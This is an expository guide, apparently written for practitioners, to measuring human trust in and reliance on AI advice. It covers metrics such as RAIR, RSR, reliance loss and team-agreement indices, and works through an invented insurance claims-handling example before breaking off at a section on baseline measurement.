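He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, therefore also use the switch rate, which covers only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed:

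switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

The handlers switch to the AI's advice in 400 of the 700 cases where they initially disagree with it, or 57%. This measure excludes cases where the handlers already agreed with the AI, but it counts the 280 good switches and the 120 bad ones alike. He et al. pair it with accuracy after initial disagreement, which is 460 / 700, or 66%, in the trial.

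When the decision is an amount, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a handler first values a repair at £4,000, the system advises £6,000 and the handler settles on £5,500, the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the handler ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. It also doesn't include the correct answer, so the weight alone can't show whether the handler was right to follow the advice.

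### RAIR and RSR

To separate good switches from bad ones, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates:

RAIR = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = correct first answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

In the trial, RAIR is 280 / 400, or .70, and RSR is 180 / 300, or .60. Both leave out cases where the handler and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the handler relied on the AI or on their own judgment. A perfect score on both is 1, but Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

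Neither rate means much alone, because a handler who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never switches has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. If people switch at the same rate whether or not the advice is right, their RAIR and RSR add up to about 1. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 therefore shows how well people tell good advice from bad. The handlers switch to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time, so their RAIR is .70, their RSR is .60, and the sum exceeds 1 by .30.

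Schemmer and colleagues introduced these measures in an experiment that asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right on half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, a sum of 101.5%. They interpreted the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they were mostly reluctant to switch at all. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell slightly to 69.5%. The sum rose to 108.4%, a small gain in telling right advice from wrong.

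Other explanations mainly make people follow AI advice more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. They also lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with giving no explanation, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like an improvement.

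A combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If a system is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise such a score, even if they have learned nothing about when it fails.

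RAIR and RSR also show whether it is worth having both a person and an AI. The final decisions beat the AI alone if the errors that people catch outnumber the good advice they reject:

RSR × (cases first right, AI wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases first wrong, AI right)

In the trial this is 180 against 120, a gain of 60 correct decisions, or 3 percentage points. To beat the handlers alone, good switches must also outnumber bad ones. There were 280 good switches and 120 bad ones, a gain of 8 points. The condition depends on the number of cases as well as the two rates. If the AI improved until only 100 of its errors fell on claims that handlers had right, an RSR of .60 would save 60 decisions, while the same RAIR would still lose 120.

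### What counts as over-reliance

Researchers have no agreed formula for measuring "over-reliance" or "under-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies since 2018, selected from 729 search results across two databases, and identifies three views of what makes reliance appropriate.

Ten studies take the traditional view and compare only the advice with the final decision. They count anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as over-relying, even if that person had chosen it before seeing the advice. Ten other studies use RAIR and RSR, which exclude such cases. The remaining two take the review's "dominance view" and label every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as a beneficial or detrimental effect of the technology.

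The choice matters a great deal. Applied to the same 2,000 invented judgements, four definitions give these results:

| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice (traditional) | 220 / 400 = 55% | 120 / 1,600 = 7.5% |
| Disagreements where the person was first right, or first wrong (1 − RSR, 1 − RAIR) | 120 / 300 = 40% | 120 / 400 = 30% |
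| All initial disagreements | 120 / 700 = 17% | 120 / 700 = 17% |
| All first answers that were right, or those that were wrong while the AI was right | 120 / 1,500 = 8% | 120 / 400 = 30% |

Depending on the definition it uses, an insurer could truthfully report that its handlers over-rely on AI advice far more than, about as much as, or far less than they under-rely on it. Anyone who publishes such a rate should therefore include the counts behind it so that others can recalculate it. They should also copy formulas with care. For example, the appendix by Raees and Papangelis gives the third definition in the table but inverts the formula for the weight of advice.

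The review also shows that little of this research concerns people doing their own jobs. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most tasks had a fixed answer that people could accept or reject. The formulas apply to a claims department, but typical values from these experiments may not be typical there.

### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

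A team can lose accuracy because it follows the AI too much or too little, or because it follows the AI in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. Their measure of how much people rely is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer, which is the switch rate under another name. They then compare four scores:

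- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer.
- R, the benchmark, is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- Rₘ is the best score for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
- B is the score that the real people achieved.

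Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of what combining the person and the AI could have gained.

Handlers with perfect hindsight would follow the AI in only the 400 disagreements where it was right and reach 95% accuracy, missing only the 100 claims that both they and the AI got wrong. The real handlers also followed the AI in 400 disagreements, so they relied on it the right amount. They fell short of 95% only because some of those were the wrong cases.

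But handlers can't know in advance which disagreements the AI has right. Suppose 300 of the disagreements concern windscreen claims, with the AI right in 240, and 400 concern injury claims, with the AI right in 160. An ideal handler who knew only these figures would follow the AI on every windscreen claim and never on an injury claim. Doing so would give the right answer in 480 disagreements and 84% of all claims. This ideal handler would follow the AI in 43% of disagreements, while the real handlers followed it in 57%.

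| | With hindsight | Knowing only the claim type |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, R₀ | 80% | 80% |
| Benchmark, R | 95% | 84% |
| Best score at the handlers' own switch rate, Rₘ | 95% | 83% |
| Actual score, B | 83% | 83% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | .25 |
| Discrimination loss | .80 | 0 |

The problem the insurer identifies therefore depends on the benchmark. Using the first column, it would train handlers to spot bad advice. Using the second, it could start with a simpler step and tell them to trust their own judgement on injury claims. Guo and colleagues treat a hindsight score as an upper bound on what is achievable and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases. They checked that their conclusions held under both.

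Those conclusions changed how published work was interpreted. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help on law-school admission questions, found that explanations did not improve their scores, and suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept, so a general warning to be more sceptical would have helped little.

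A second reanalysis, of Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's work on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. In such a task, low accuracy among people who overrule the AI shows little about their judgement, because they almost never have a good reason to overrule it.

### Answering before or after seeing the advice

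Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) require people to answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 include this design. In most workplaces, however, the recommendation is already on the screen when a person opens the file.

Whether people answer before seeing the AI's advice probably changes how they use it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to judge advice on it, and they cite evidence that answering first can reduce over-reliance. But people may also cling to their first answer, which could help explain the low RAIR in the experiment. When people see the advice immediately, they may start from the AI's answer and look for reasons to accept it.

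It is uncertain how much the timing of AI advice matters. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, showing some of them the AI's prediction immediately and others only after they had made their own. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues later showed that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, so similar accuracy does not prove that both used the advice equally well.

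If the insurer's live system will show its recommendation at once, an RSR from an answer-first trial may be too high. The insurer could check this by adding a group of handlers who see the advice immediately. In the invented trial, the AI was wrong on 400 claims. Handlers were right on 300 of these (75%) when working alone, and on 180 (45%) when they answered first and then saw the advice. If the new group were right on 40% of the same claims, the insurer would know that showing the advice immediately lowers accuracy by another five percentage points. It would not know which handlers the advice had swayed, because the new group gives no first answers. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that a statistical model built from cases that people solved without AI could estimate those missing answers.

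### Expert teams in a quiz tournament

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who were good at the task and wanted to win. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI agents, which other participants had built for the event. In one phase, a team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 before-and-after decisions.

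The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for always picking the best available AI answer. When a team was wrong at first and correct help was available, it missed the opportunity in 3.9% of cases. When a team was right at first, AI advice misled it in 1.7% of cases.

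Gor and colleagues conclude from these two figures that under-reliance is the bigger problem. But the figures have different kinds of denominator, like those in the last row of the table of definitions. The 1.7% appears to be a share of all 666 correct first answers, including hundreds where the AI teammates agreed with the team and could not mislead it. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed with the team's correct answer, the team abandoned that answer 12.9% of the time. On that basis over-reliance is the more common error, although the 12.9% represents only eight decisions.

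Teams missed 3.9% of opportunities on average, but 16.9% when they were confident and wrong. They missed 64.5% when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, although there were only 31 such cases. An organisation that buys a second AI system to check the first should look for this pattern, because the second system can also confirm a person's mistake.

Even so, the players used correct advice far more readily than the people judging hotel reviews, who rejected 60–70% of it. Quiz players often know when they don't have an answer, and the right one is often easy to recognise when they hear it. People judging whether a review is fake have no such signal. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the accuracy results are out of date, but the study design would work equally well with newer systems.

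### How closely trust scores predict reliance

Published links between trust scores and reliance vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. If the scores predicted reliance well, an organisation could skip the trial.

| Source | Trust in | Reliance | Size of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopka and colleagues | One piece of health advice | Switching to the advice | r = .35 |
| *Show me the evidence* | A fact-checking system | Agreeing with the AI | r = .425 |
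| *Trustworthy FinAInce* | AI in general | Stated intention to rely | β = .227 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | One AI adviser | RAIR | coefficient .06 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | One AI adviser | RSR | coefficient −.05 |

The largest correlation between trust and agreement with the AI, .425, is also the most doubtful. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports it across all participants, but the correlation was negative within each of the three explanation groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). The pooled correlation can be positive only if the groups differed sharply in both trust and agreement, or if someone reversed a scale in one of the analyses. In either case, the figure would not justify telling a manager that the more trusting members of a team follow the AI more.

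*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) measured what people said they would do with financial advice, so its results are not evidence about behaviour. The link between these stated intentions and general trust in AI shrank from .227 to .053 once the analysis included how people judged the advice itself. Kopka and colleagues similarly found that general attitudes to technology hardly predict who follows a particular recommendation.

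The two coefficients from Schemmer and colleagues are probably unstandardised, which would make the effects larger than they look. The paper labels them standardised, but its other coefficients match raw differences between the groups. For instance, average changes in confidence of 0.19 and 0.06 appear as an effect of .13. If so, each extra point on the seven-point trust scale went with about 6 percentage points more RAIR and 5 points less RSR. The reported test statistics imply correlations of roughly .2 for RAIR and −.2 for RSR.

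People with more trust therefore accepted more good advice and more bad advice, in nearly equal measure. Their trust scores gave some indication of how often they would follow the AI, but almost none of whether they would follow it at the right times. Even a correlation of .35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in switching. An insurer can use trust scores to help explain reliance it has observed, but not as a substitute for observing it.

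### The objection that researchers measure one thing under two names

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance separately but measure them in largely the same way. In a typical study, researchers vary an AI's accuracy and count how often people follow its advice. Some call the result calibrated trust and others call it appropriate reliance, so such a study cannot show that people's trust is well calibrated while their reliance is inappropriate, or the reverse.

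How much people trust a system does not always predict whether they follow its advice when they should. A handler may know that the system is right 80% of the time but not which recommendations are wrong, and a deadline can make someone who distrusts the system accept every recommendation.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses reliance as a proxy for trust because no definitive measure of the inner attitude exists. It defines miscalibration as the difference between the reward a team could have earned with the best decisions and the reward it did earn. With one point for each correct decision, the claims team's miscalibration would be 340 (2,000 − 1,660). But the handler and the AI were both wrong on 100 of those 340 claims, so changing whom the handler trusted could not have recovered those points. The figure is a useful measure of lost performance,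 but calling it a measure of trust adds no information.

The objection is strong against studies that infer trust from behaviour alone, but weaker against those that measure both, as Schemmer and colleagues did. The insurer can easily address it by comparing handlers' estimates of the system's accuracy with the RAIR and RSR from their decisions. If the estimates are accurate but RSR is low, handlers need help recognising individual errors. If the estimates are wrong, handlers first need to see the accuracy figures.

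Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration requires someone to know which advice was correct, which they think is possible only in "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. They describe a hiker whose AI tool correctly identifies the shorter of two paths. The hiker follows this advice, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is injured. It might have been better to ask whether to wait or turn back.

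Benk and Sokol are right that the framework by Guo and colleagues assumes known payoffs and a settled decision problem, and that the hiker in their example has neither. Better mathematics of this kind is therefore not all the field needs, but the formulas still apply where those assumptions are met. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

An insurer can look up whether a policy covers a cracked windscreen, but not how far an injury will reduce someone's earnings over twenty years. For disputed claims, it could ask three senior handlers to judge each file independently, then calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) only where they agree. It should also report the share of files on which they disagreed, because the scores exclude them.

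### When the AI is an agent and gives no single piece of advice

All these formulas compare a decision with a recommendation. Suppose the insurer in the example replaces its system with an agent that reads the file, requests missing documents, negotiates with the garage and drafts the settlement. A handler may see forty steps or only the finished letter, and has no first answer of their own to switch from. The insurer can instead measure four kinds of behaviour.

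**Delegation** is the choice to hand over a task before seeing any result. The overall share of tasks delegated has the same weakness as the agreement rate. Two better measures are the share of tasks the agent can do well that people delegate, and the share of tasks it would do badly that they keep. To calculate the second, the insurer needs to run the agent privately on a sample of the tasks that handlers kept.

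The other phase of the quiz tournament offers a rare measurement of delegation. AI teammates could answer on the team's behalf without asking, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could mute a teammate for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues compared these choices with those of an imaginary team that knew every result in advance, which revealed gains and timing errors that a count of muted agents would have missed. Muting earned points for eight of the nine teams, which captured 79% of the possible gain. Of the muting decisions, 9% came at the best moment, 73% too late and 18% too early. The late ones were often only slightly late, but the early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average.

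**Review depth** is how much of the agent's work a person examines before approving it. Logs can show which documents a handler opened and for how long, but not whether the handler read them. The share of planted errors that reviewers find is stronger evidence. The insurer should calculate it separately for serious and trivial errors, since a reviewer who catches every typo may still miss a payment to the wrong person.

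**Interruption** is stopping or redirecting the agent during a task. Suppose 20 of 100 runs go wrong, and handlers stop 12 of those and 8 of the 80 sound runs. They have interrupted 60% of the bad runs, a measure similar to RSR, and 10% of the good ones, a measure similar to the rate of failing to use good advice. The number of steps between the agent's first error and the interruption also matters, because a handler who steps in after the agent has, for example, sent a letter is too late to prevent much.

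**Rework** is the time people spend correcting work they had already accepted, including claims they have to reopen. It measures effort that approval rates leave out. But an error nobody notices causes no rework, so a careless team can look efficient. The insurer therefore needs to recheck a random sample of accepted work.

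## From individual answers to the trust of a team

Trust scores and reliance rates are measured for individuals, and a manager who wants one figure for a team usually averages them. The average hides how far members differ. Suppose all 40 handlers in one version of the invented claims team answer 4 to "I can trust the system", on a scale of 1 to 7, while in another version 20 answer 2 and 20 answer 6. Both teams average 4, but nobody in the second team gave that answer. If trust affects the second team's decisions at all, whether a handler questions the system's advice or quickly approves it may depend on who opens the customer's file.

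In *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush treat trust in AI as existing at both the individual and the team level, and argue that how much it varies within a team helps explain performance. An experiment by Chung et al. offers some support. Thirty teams, each with two people and two software agents, moved coloured blocks in ten trials and rated every teammate and the whole team after each trial. Teams that finished faster had higher trust in the team and closer agreement in their ratings. However, the agents' reliability varied between 50% and 100%, and more reliable agents could have caused the speed, the trust and the agreement.

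### What to ask each member

The item "I trust the system" measures a handler's own attitude, while "my team trusts the system" measures the handler's perception of colleagues' attitudes. The answers can differ widely. If handlers average 3 on the first item and 5.5 on the second, most of them privately doubt the system but believe their colleagues trust it, perhaps because nobody has complained in a meeting.

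The insurer should use the first wording to predict a handler's decisions or compare trust with the system's accuracy. The second wording measures the team's norm, such as whether someone who overrules the system would expect support, or what a new recruit will learn to think. The second can't replace the first, because people misjudge their colleagues.

Whether a person trusts the team as a whole, counting the AI as a member, is a separate question. Researchers first developed scales for this with human teams. Adams (2006), for example, tested a Team Trust Scale for Canada's defence research agency. For teams that include machines, *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) uses an eight-item scale whose wording works for any teammate or for the whole team. Participants answer it before, halfway through and after an hour-long search-and-rescue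 simulation. Every ten minutes, they also rate how far they trust each agent, and the team as a whole, to do what is expected from then on. Separate ratings show whether one drone's mistake lowers trust only in that drone or in its teammates too.

Many papers that claim to measure team trust do neither of these things. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a 2025 review of experiments, found that researchers typically measure whether people trust the agents. In *Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, Wildman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to study trust in other directions and above the level of the individual.

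### How far the members agree

The most common index of agreement, r<sub>wg</sub>, compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the members' answers to one item, and σ² is the variance expected if every option were equally likely. For an item with A options, σ² is (A² − 1) / 12, so a seven-point item gives (49 − 1) / 12 = 4. The four invented teams below each have 40 members and an average answer of 4.

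| Answers | s² | r<sub>wg</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 answer 2, 10 answer 4, 15 answer 6 | 3 | .25 |
| 20 answer 2, 20 answer 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 answer 1, 20 answer 7 | 9 | −1.25 |

These variances are calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of members. Most statistical software divides by one less than that, which would give the 2-and-6 team an index of −.03 and a team of four with the same split an index of −.33. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, lists this mismatch among the weaknesses of r<sub>wg</sub>.

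An index of 0 means that answers vary as much as random ones, but the 2-and-6 team's answers are far from random, because they form two camps, each in perfect agreement. A common recommendation is to reset negative values to 0, which would make the bottom two teams in the table look identical. O'Neill reports the objection that resetting them discards information, since a negative value often indicates a split.

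When a split has a plausible reason, analysts can calculate agreement within each subgroup. If the handlers who answer 2 work on injury claims and those who answer 6 work on windscreens, agreement is perfect in both subgroups. The low agreement across the whole team then reflects a real difference in the system's accuracy between the two types of claim, and a campaign to make the team's answers more alike would make its trust less well calibrated.

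### Comparing several teams

Intraclass correlations describe a set of teams, so they require more than one. Suppose the 40 handlers work in eight groups of five. An analysis of variance separates the differences among their answers into a mean square between groups (MSB), which grows as the group averages move apart, and a mean square within groups (MSW), which is the typical variance among members of the same group. With k members in each group:

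ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

ICC(1) estimates how much of the variation in individual answers comes from group membership. ICC(2) estimates the reliability of the group averages, meaning how similar the differences between them would be if other people from the same groups had answered. If the between-group mean square (MSB) is 5, the within-group mean square (MSW) is 2 and each group has five members, ICC(1) is 3 / 13, or .23, and ICC(2) is 3 / 5, or .60. With 20 members in each group and the same ICC(1), ICC(2) would be .86, even though members would agree no more than before. A large department's average can therefore be reliable even when few of its staff gave answers close to it.

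ICC(1) can be low even when the members of each group agree. If nearly everyone in all eight groups answers 4, r<sub>wg</sub> is close to 1 in each group, but ICC(1) can be close to 0 because the groups don't differ.

### Why a cutoff of .70 is a poor guide

Researchers often use these indices to justify averaging individual answers, as LeBreton and Senter (2008) note in *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement*. A common rule of thumb is to accept the average if r<sub>wg</sub> is at least .70. A team can pass or fail because of choices unrelated to how much its members agree.

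The number of items is one of them. For a scale with J items, the usual version of the index is:

r<sub>wg(J)</sub> = J(1 − s̄²/σ²) / [J(1 − s̄²/σ²) + s̄²/σ²]

where s̄² is the average variance of the items. Take the team with 15 handlers at 2, ten at 4 and 15 at 6, and suppose they answer every item that way. On one item the index is .25. On the three-item S-TIAS it is .50, and on the seven trust items of the Jian scale it is .70. The team would pass, with three-quarters of its members in opposing camps. O'Neill also describes versions of the index that don't rise with the number of items.

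The index also depends on the choice of σ². In *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014) object that equal chances for every option describe only people with no shared bias. Unsure respondents may choose options near the middle, and staff who must give their names may lean towards the answer their manager wants. If careless answers fell on the seven options in the proportions 1:2:3:4:3:2:1, σ² would be 2.5 instead of 4, and a team with a variance of 1.2 would have an index of .52 instead of .70. Meyer and colleagues also point out a conflict of interest, because researchers who hope to find agreement choose the standard for it.

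High averages also inflate the index, so a team with high trust will tend to appear more in agreement than one with moderate trust. When a team averages 6.5 on a seven-point item, its variance can't exceed 2.75, so r<sub>wg</sub> can't fall below .31 under the usual formula.

A chart of how many people chose each answer is more useful to an insurer than any cutoff. If the insurer also wants a number, the average deviation is easier to interpret because it is the typical distance between a member's answer and the team's average. It is 2 points for the 2-and-6 team and 1.5 for the team with three camps. Whether that is too much depends on the decision. A split that is harmless when choosing a training date could be serious if similar customers receive different treatment.

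### A table of who trusts whom

Even a full set of answers about the system covers only part of a trust structure. A new handler may trust the system because a colleague vouches for it, and a payments clerk may depend on its output without knowing the system exists. A table with one row for each relation shows where trust is based on evidence and where it is based on an assumption. Here is part of such a table for the invented insurer.

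| Who trusts | Whom or what, for which task | What supports the trust | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | The AI system, to assess windscreen claims | Experience and accuracy reports | Trust score, RAIR and RSR for those claims |
| New handler | An experienced colleague, to say when the system is reliable | The colleague's reputation | Compare the colleague's accuracy estimates with the system's record |
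| Supervisor | Handlers, to catch wrong refusals | A sample checked every Friday | Share of planted wrong refusals that handlers catch |
| Payments clerk | Handler and system together, to approve the right amount | An approval mark on the file | Ask what the clerk thinks the handler checked |
| Customer | Handler, to decide the claim fairly | The decision letter and the right to appeal | Customer survey and successful appeals |
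| Handler | IT staff, to announce changes to the system | Past announcements | Ask whether handlers noticed the last update |

To fill in the table, the insurer can ask each person two things: whose work they accept without checking, and what they believe someone else has already checked. The clerk may trust handlers to recalculate every amount, while handlers trust the payments office to do it, when in fact nobody does. A questionnaire about the AI system would miss this, and the clerk couldn't answer it.

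Interviews can also show how much a team's trust depends on one person. If 25 of the 40 handlers name the same colleague as their guide to the system, an error in that colleague's judgement could mislead most of the team.

Each AI system needs its own row, because experience with one can affect trust in another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes earlier evidence of a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Chung and Yang studied people working with two agents at once. More participants shifted their rating of one agent towards their view of the other than away from it, and some showed neither bias, according to Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026). An insurer that adds a fraud detector should therefore measure trust in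 its claims system again, even if that system hasn't changed.

Trust also depends on a person's position in the team. In another experiment by Chung and Yang, a human leader directed one person and two agents. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) reports that leaders' trust in the humans stayed stable, while their trust in agents fell when the agents had low ability and fell more when they had low integrity. The experiment varied the agents' qualities, so it can't show that leaders would forgive a person for the same failings, but it suggests recording supervisors' trust separately from that of the handlers they manage.

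### Trust passed from one teammate to another

*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) tested whether people adjust their trust in a machine after hearing a teammate's opinion of it. Fifteen pairs searched simulated sites for threats with two drones, one accurate 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each participant was randomly assigned one of the drones. Participants rated the drone they had just used and sent the rating to their teammate. They then rated their teammate and the drone their teammate had used.

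The researchers modelled a person's expected trust as α / (α + β), where α stands for accumulated good experience and β for bad. A drone's successes add to α and its failures add to β. A teammate's opinion also counts, in proportion to trust in the teammate. When that opinion is lower than one's own:

increase in β = h × trust in teammate × (own previous trust − teammate's trust)

The number h is how strongly a person responds when a teammate trusts the system less than they do. A matching formula adds to α when the teammate trusts it more. Suppose Tom, the new handler, has an α and a β of 5, so his trust in the system is .50. Priya, whom he trusts at .80, tells him that hers is .10. With an h of 2, β rises by 2 × .80 × .40, or .64, and Tom's trust falls to .47. Her opinion would not affect his trust in the system if he had no trust in her.

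The model fitted participants' ratings better than one that used only their own experience. On a scale of 0 to 1, its typical error was .057 for the better drone and .082 for the worse one, compared with .085 and .107 for the experience-only model. Some improvement was inevitable, because the fuller model has two extra adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and the researchers tested it on the same ratings they had fitted it to. The experiment is good evidence that second-hand opinion can move trust, but it showed people a teammate's score just before asking for their own, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in an office.

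Under the formula, Tom's trust would fall again, to about .45, if Priya repeated her opinion a week later, even if she had seen no new claims. People may well react to repetition this way, but a team whose members do can reach agreement without learning anything about the system. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the system deserves trust. The insurer should collect ratings before a meeting about the system, so that handlers' answers reflect their own experience as far as possible.

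Team members' trust in automation can diverge even when they discuss it. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated teams whose members used automation, took turns and discussed it. Members' trust drifted apart, which the researchers describe as consistent with data from human participants. In their model, small early differences could lead to quite different final levels of trust. Studies that last only hours or days may miss this, and an average would hide it if some members' trust rose while others' fell. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or a shared display of the automation's performance, which would give everyone the same evidence to discuss.

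### Trust in the parts and trust in the whole

If handlers rate the system, their colleagues and the whole team separately, the insurer can examine how trust in the individual members relates to trust in the team. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents*, published in 2025, validates a scale for trust in a human-agent team and models team trust from trust in the individual agents. Averaging the individual ratings gives each member equal weight. A model can instead estimate the weights from data, and could show, for instance, that one distrusted agent lowers trust in the team more than a trusted one raises it.

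*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the parts need separate ratings. In its experiment, 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser whose advice they could not check themselves. The adviser worked without AI, called on an AI assistant to check the plan, or worked with an assistant that monitored the conversation automatically. In half of the six conditions, the adviser at first missed that a chosen course was invalid. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

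Adviser errors reduced trust in the adviser on every measure, including ratings of expertise, integrity and benevolence. Participants trusted the AI assistant about as much when it had caught a mistake as when there had been nothing to catch. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a pair fell on two of three items after an error, even though the pair had worked as intended. A manager who saw only the pair's ratings might have concluded that the AI check was failing.

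Participants also said how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7:

| Arrangement | No error | Error, later corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser calls on the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The drop looks much smaller with automatic monitoring, but the differences between arrangements were not statistically significant. With about 26 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A further analysis suggested that the two AI arrangements had the same effect on trust, but it left out the adviser-only groups. It is therefore still unclear whether a visible AI check protects an expert's reputation.

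The AI was also right every time, and participants saw only one short interaction, so they had little basis for judging it. An assistant that sometimes raised false alarms, or explained the rule it had applied, might have gained or lost more trust. Kim and colleagues suggest that people still held the adviser responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings rather than asking participants directly.

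Errors also made participants disagree more. The standard deviation of the expertise ratings was 1.30 after an error and 0.86 without one, so some people forgave the adviser while others did not. An insurer that tells customers when its system has corrected a handler should expect similarly mixed reactions. It should ask customers about the handler, the system and the two together, and look at the spread of each set of answers as well as the average.

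## Setting a baseline before deployment

A baseline is the set of trust, reliance and accuracy measurements that an organisation takes before it deploys a system. The organisation can't collect most of them afterwards. Once handlers in the invented claims team have worked with the AI system for a month, they can't reliably remember what they expected from it, and its advice may have changed how they judge claims on their own.

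### Decisions first, then the system version

The insurer should start by writing down which decisions the baseline will inform and what result would change each one. It might launch the system for injury claims only if handlers using its advice are right more often than either the handlers or the system alone. It might drop the supervisor's Friday check only if handlers catch at least 80% of the wrong refusals planted to test them. If nobody sets such conditions in advance, managers who already want to launch can choose whichever figure best supports launching. The conditions also determine how much data the insurer needs, since a rough average may be enough for planning training but not for deciding whether to include injury claims.

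The insurer should record the version, instructions and settings of the system it tests, the records the system can read, and the screen on which handlers see its advice. If the vendor updates the model between the trial and the launch, the baseline will not describe the system in use, and a later change in reliance may be due to the update rather than to the handlers. The insurer should also keep the test claims and the system's answers, so that it can run any new version on the same claims and see which recommendations change.

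### Expectations before any demonstration

Claims handlers should answer the first questionnaire before they see the system, including in a sales demonstration. Vendors choose the claims for the demonstration and have an incentive to pick ones the system gets right. Suppose that before the demonstration handlers expect 70 in 100 recommendations to be right, and afterwards they expect 92, when the true figure is 80. The demonstration has turned undertrust into overtrust, but an insurer that surveyed handlers only afterwards would conclude that they had trusted the system highly from the start.

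The questionnaire should measure propensity to trust machines. McGrath and colleagues used a six-item scale for this, with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". A scale about trusting people is a poor substitute. In their first study, propensity to trust people had no significant correlation with trust in any of three AI applications, while propensity to trust machines correlated with trust in all three when the application performed well.

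The insurer should also ask what handlers expect of this system, including how many recommendations in 100 they think will be right for each type of claim. An option such as "I have no basis for an answer" keeps people who don't know from choosing the middle of the scale. Each handler can create a code from personal details, such as the number of letters in their mother's first name, so that the insurer can link their answers over time without using names.

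### The same realistic cases for people and AI

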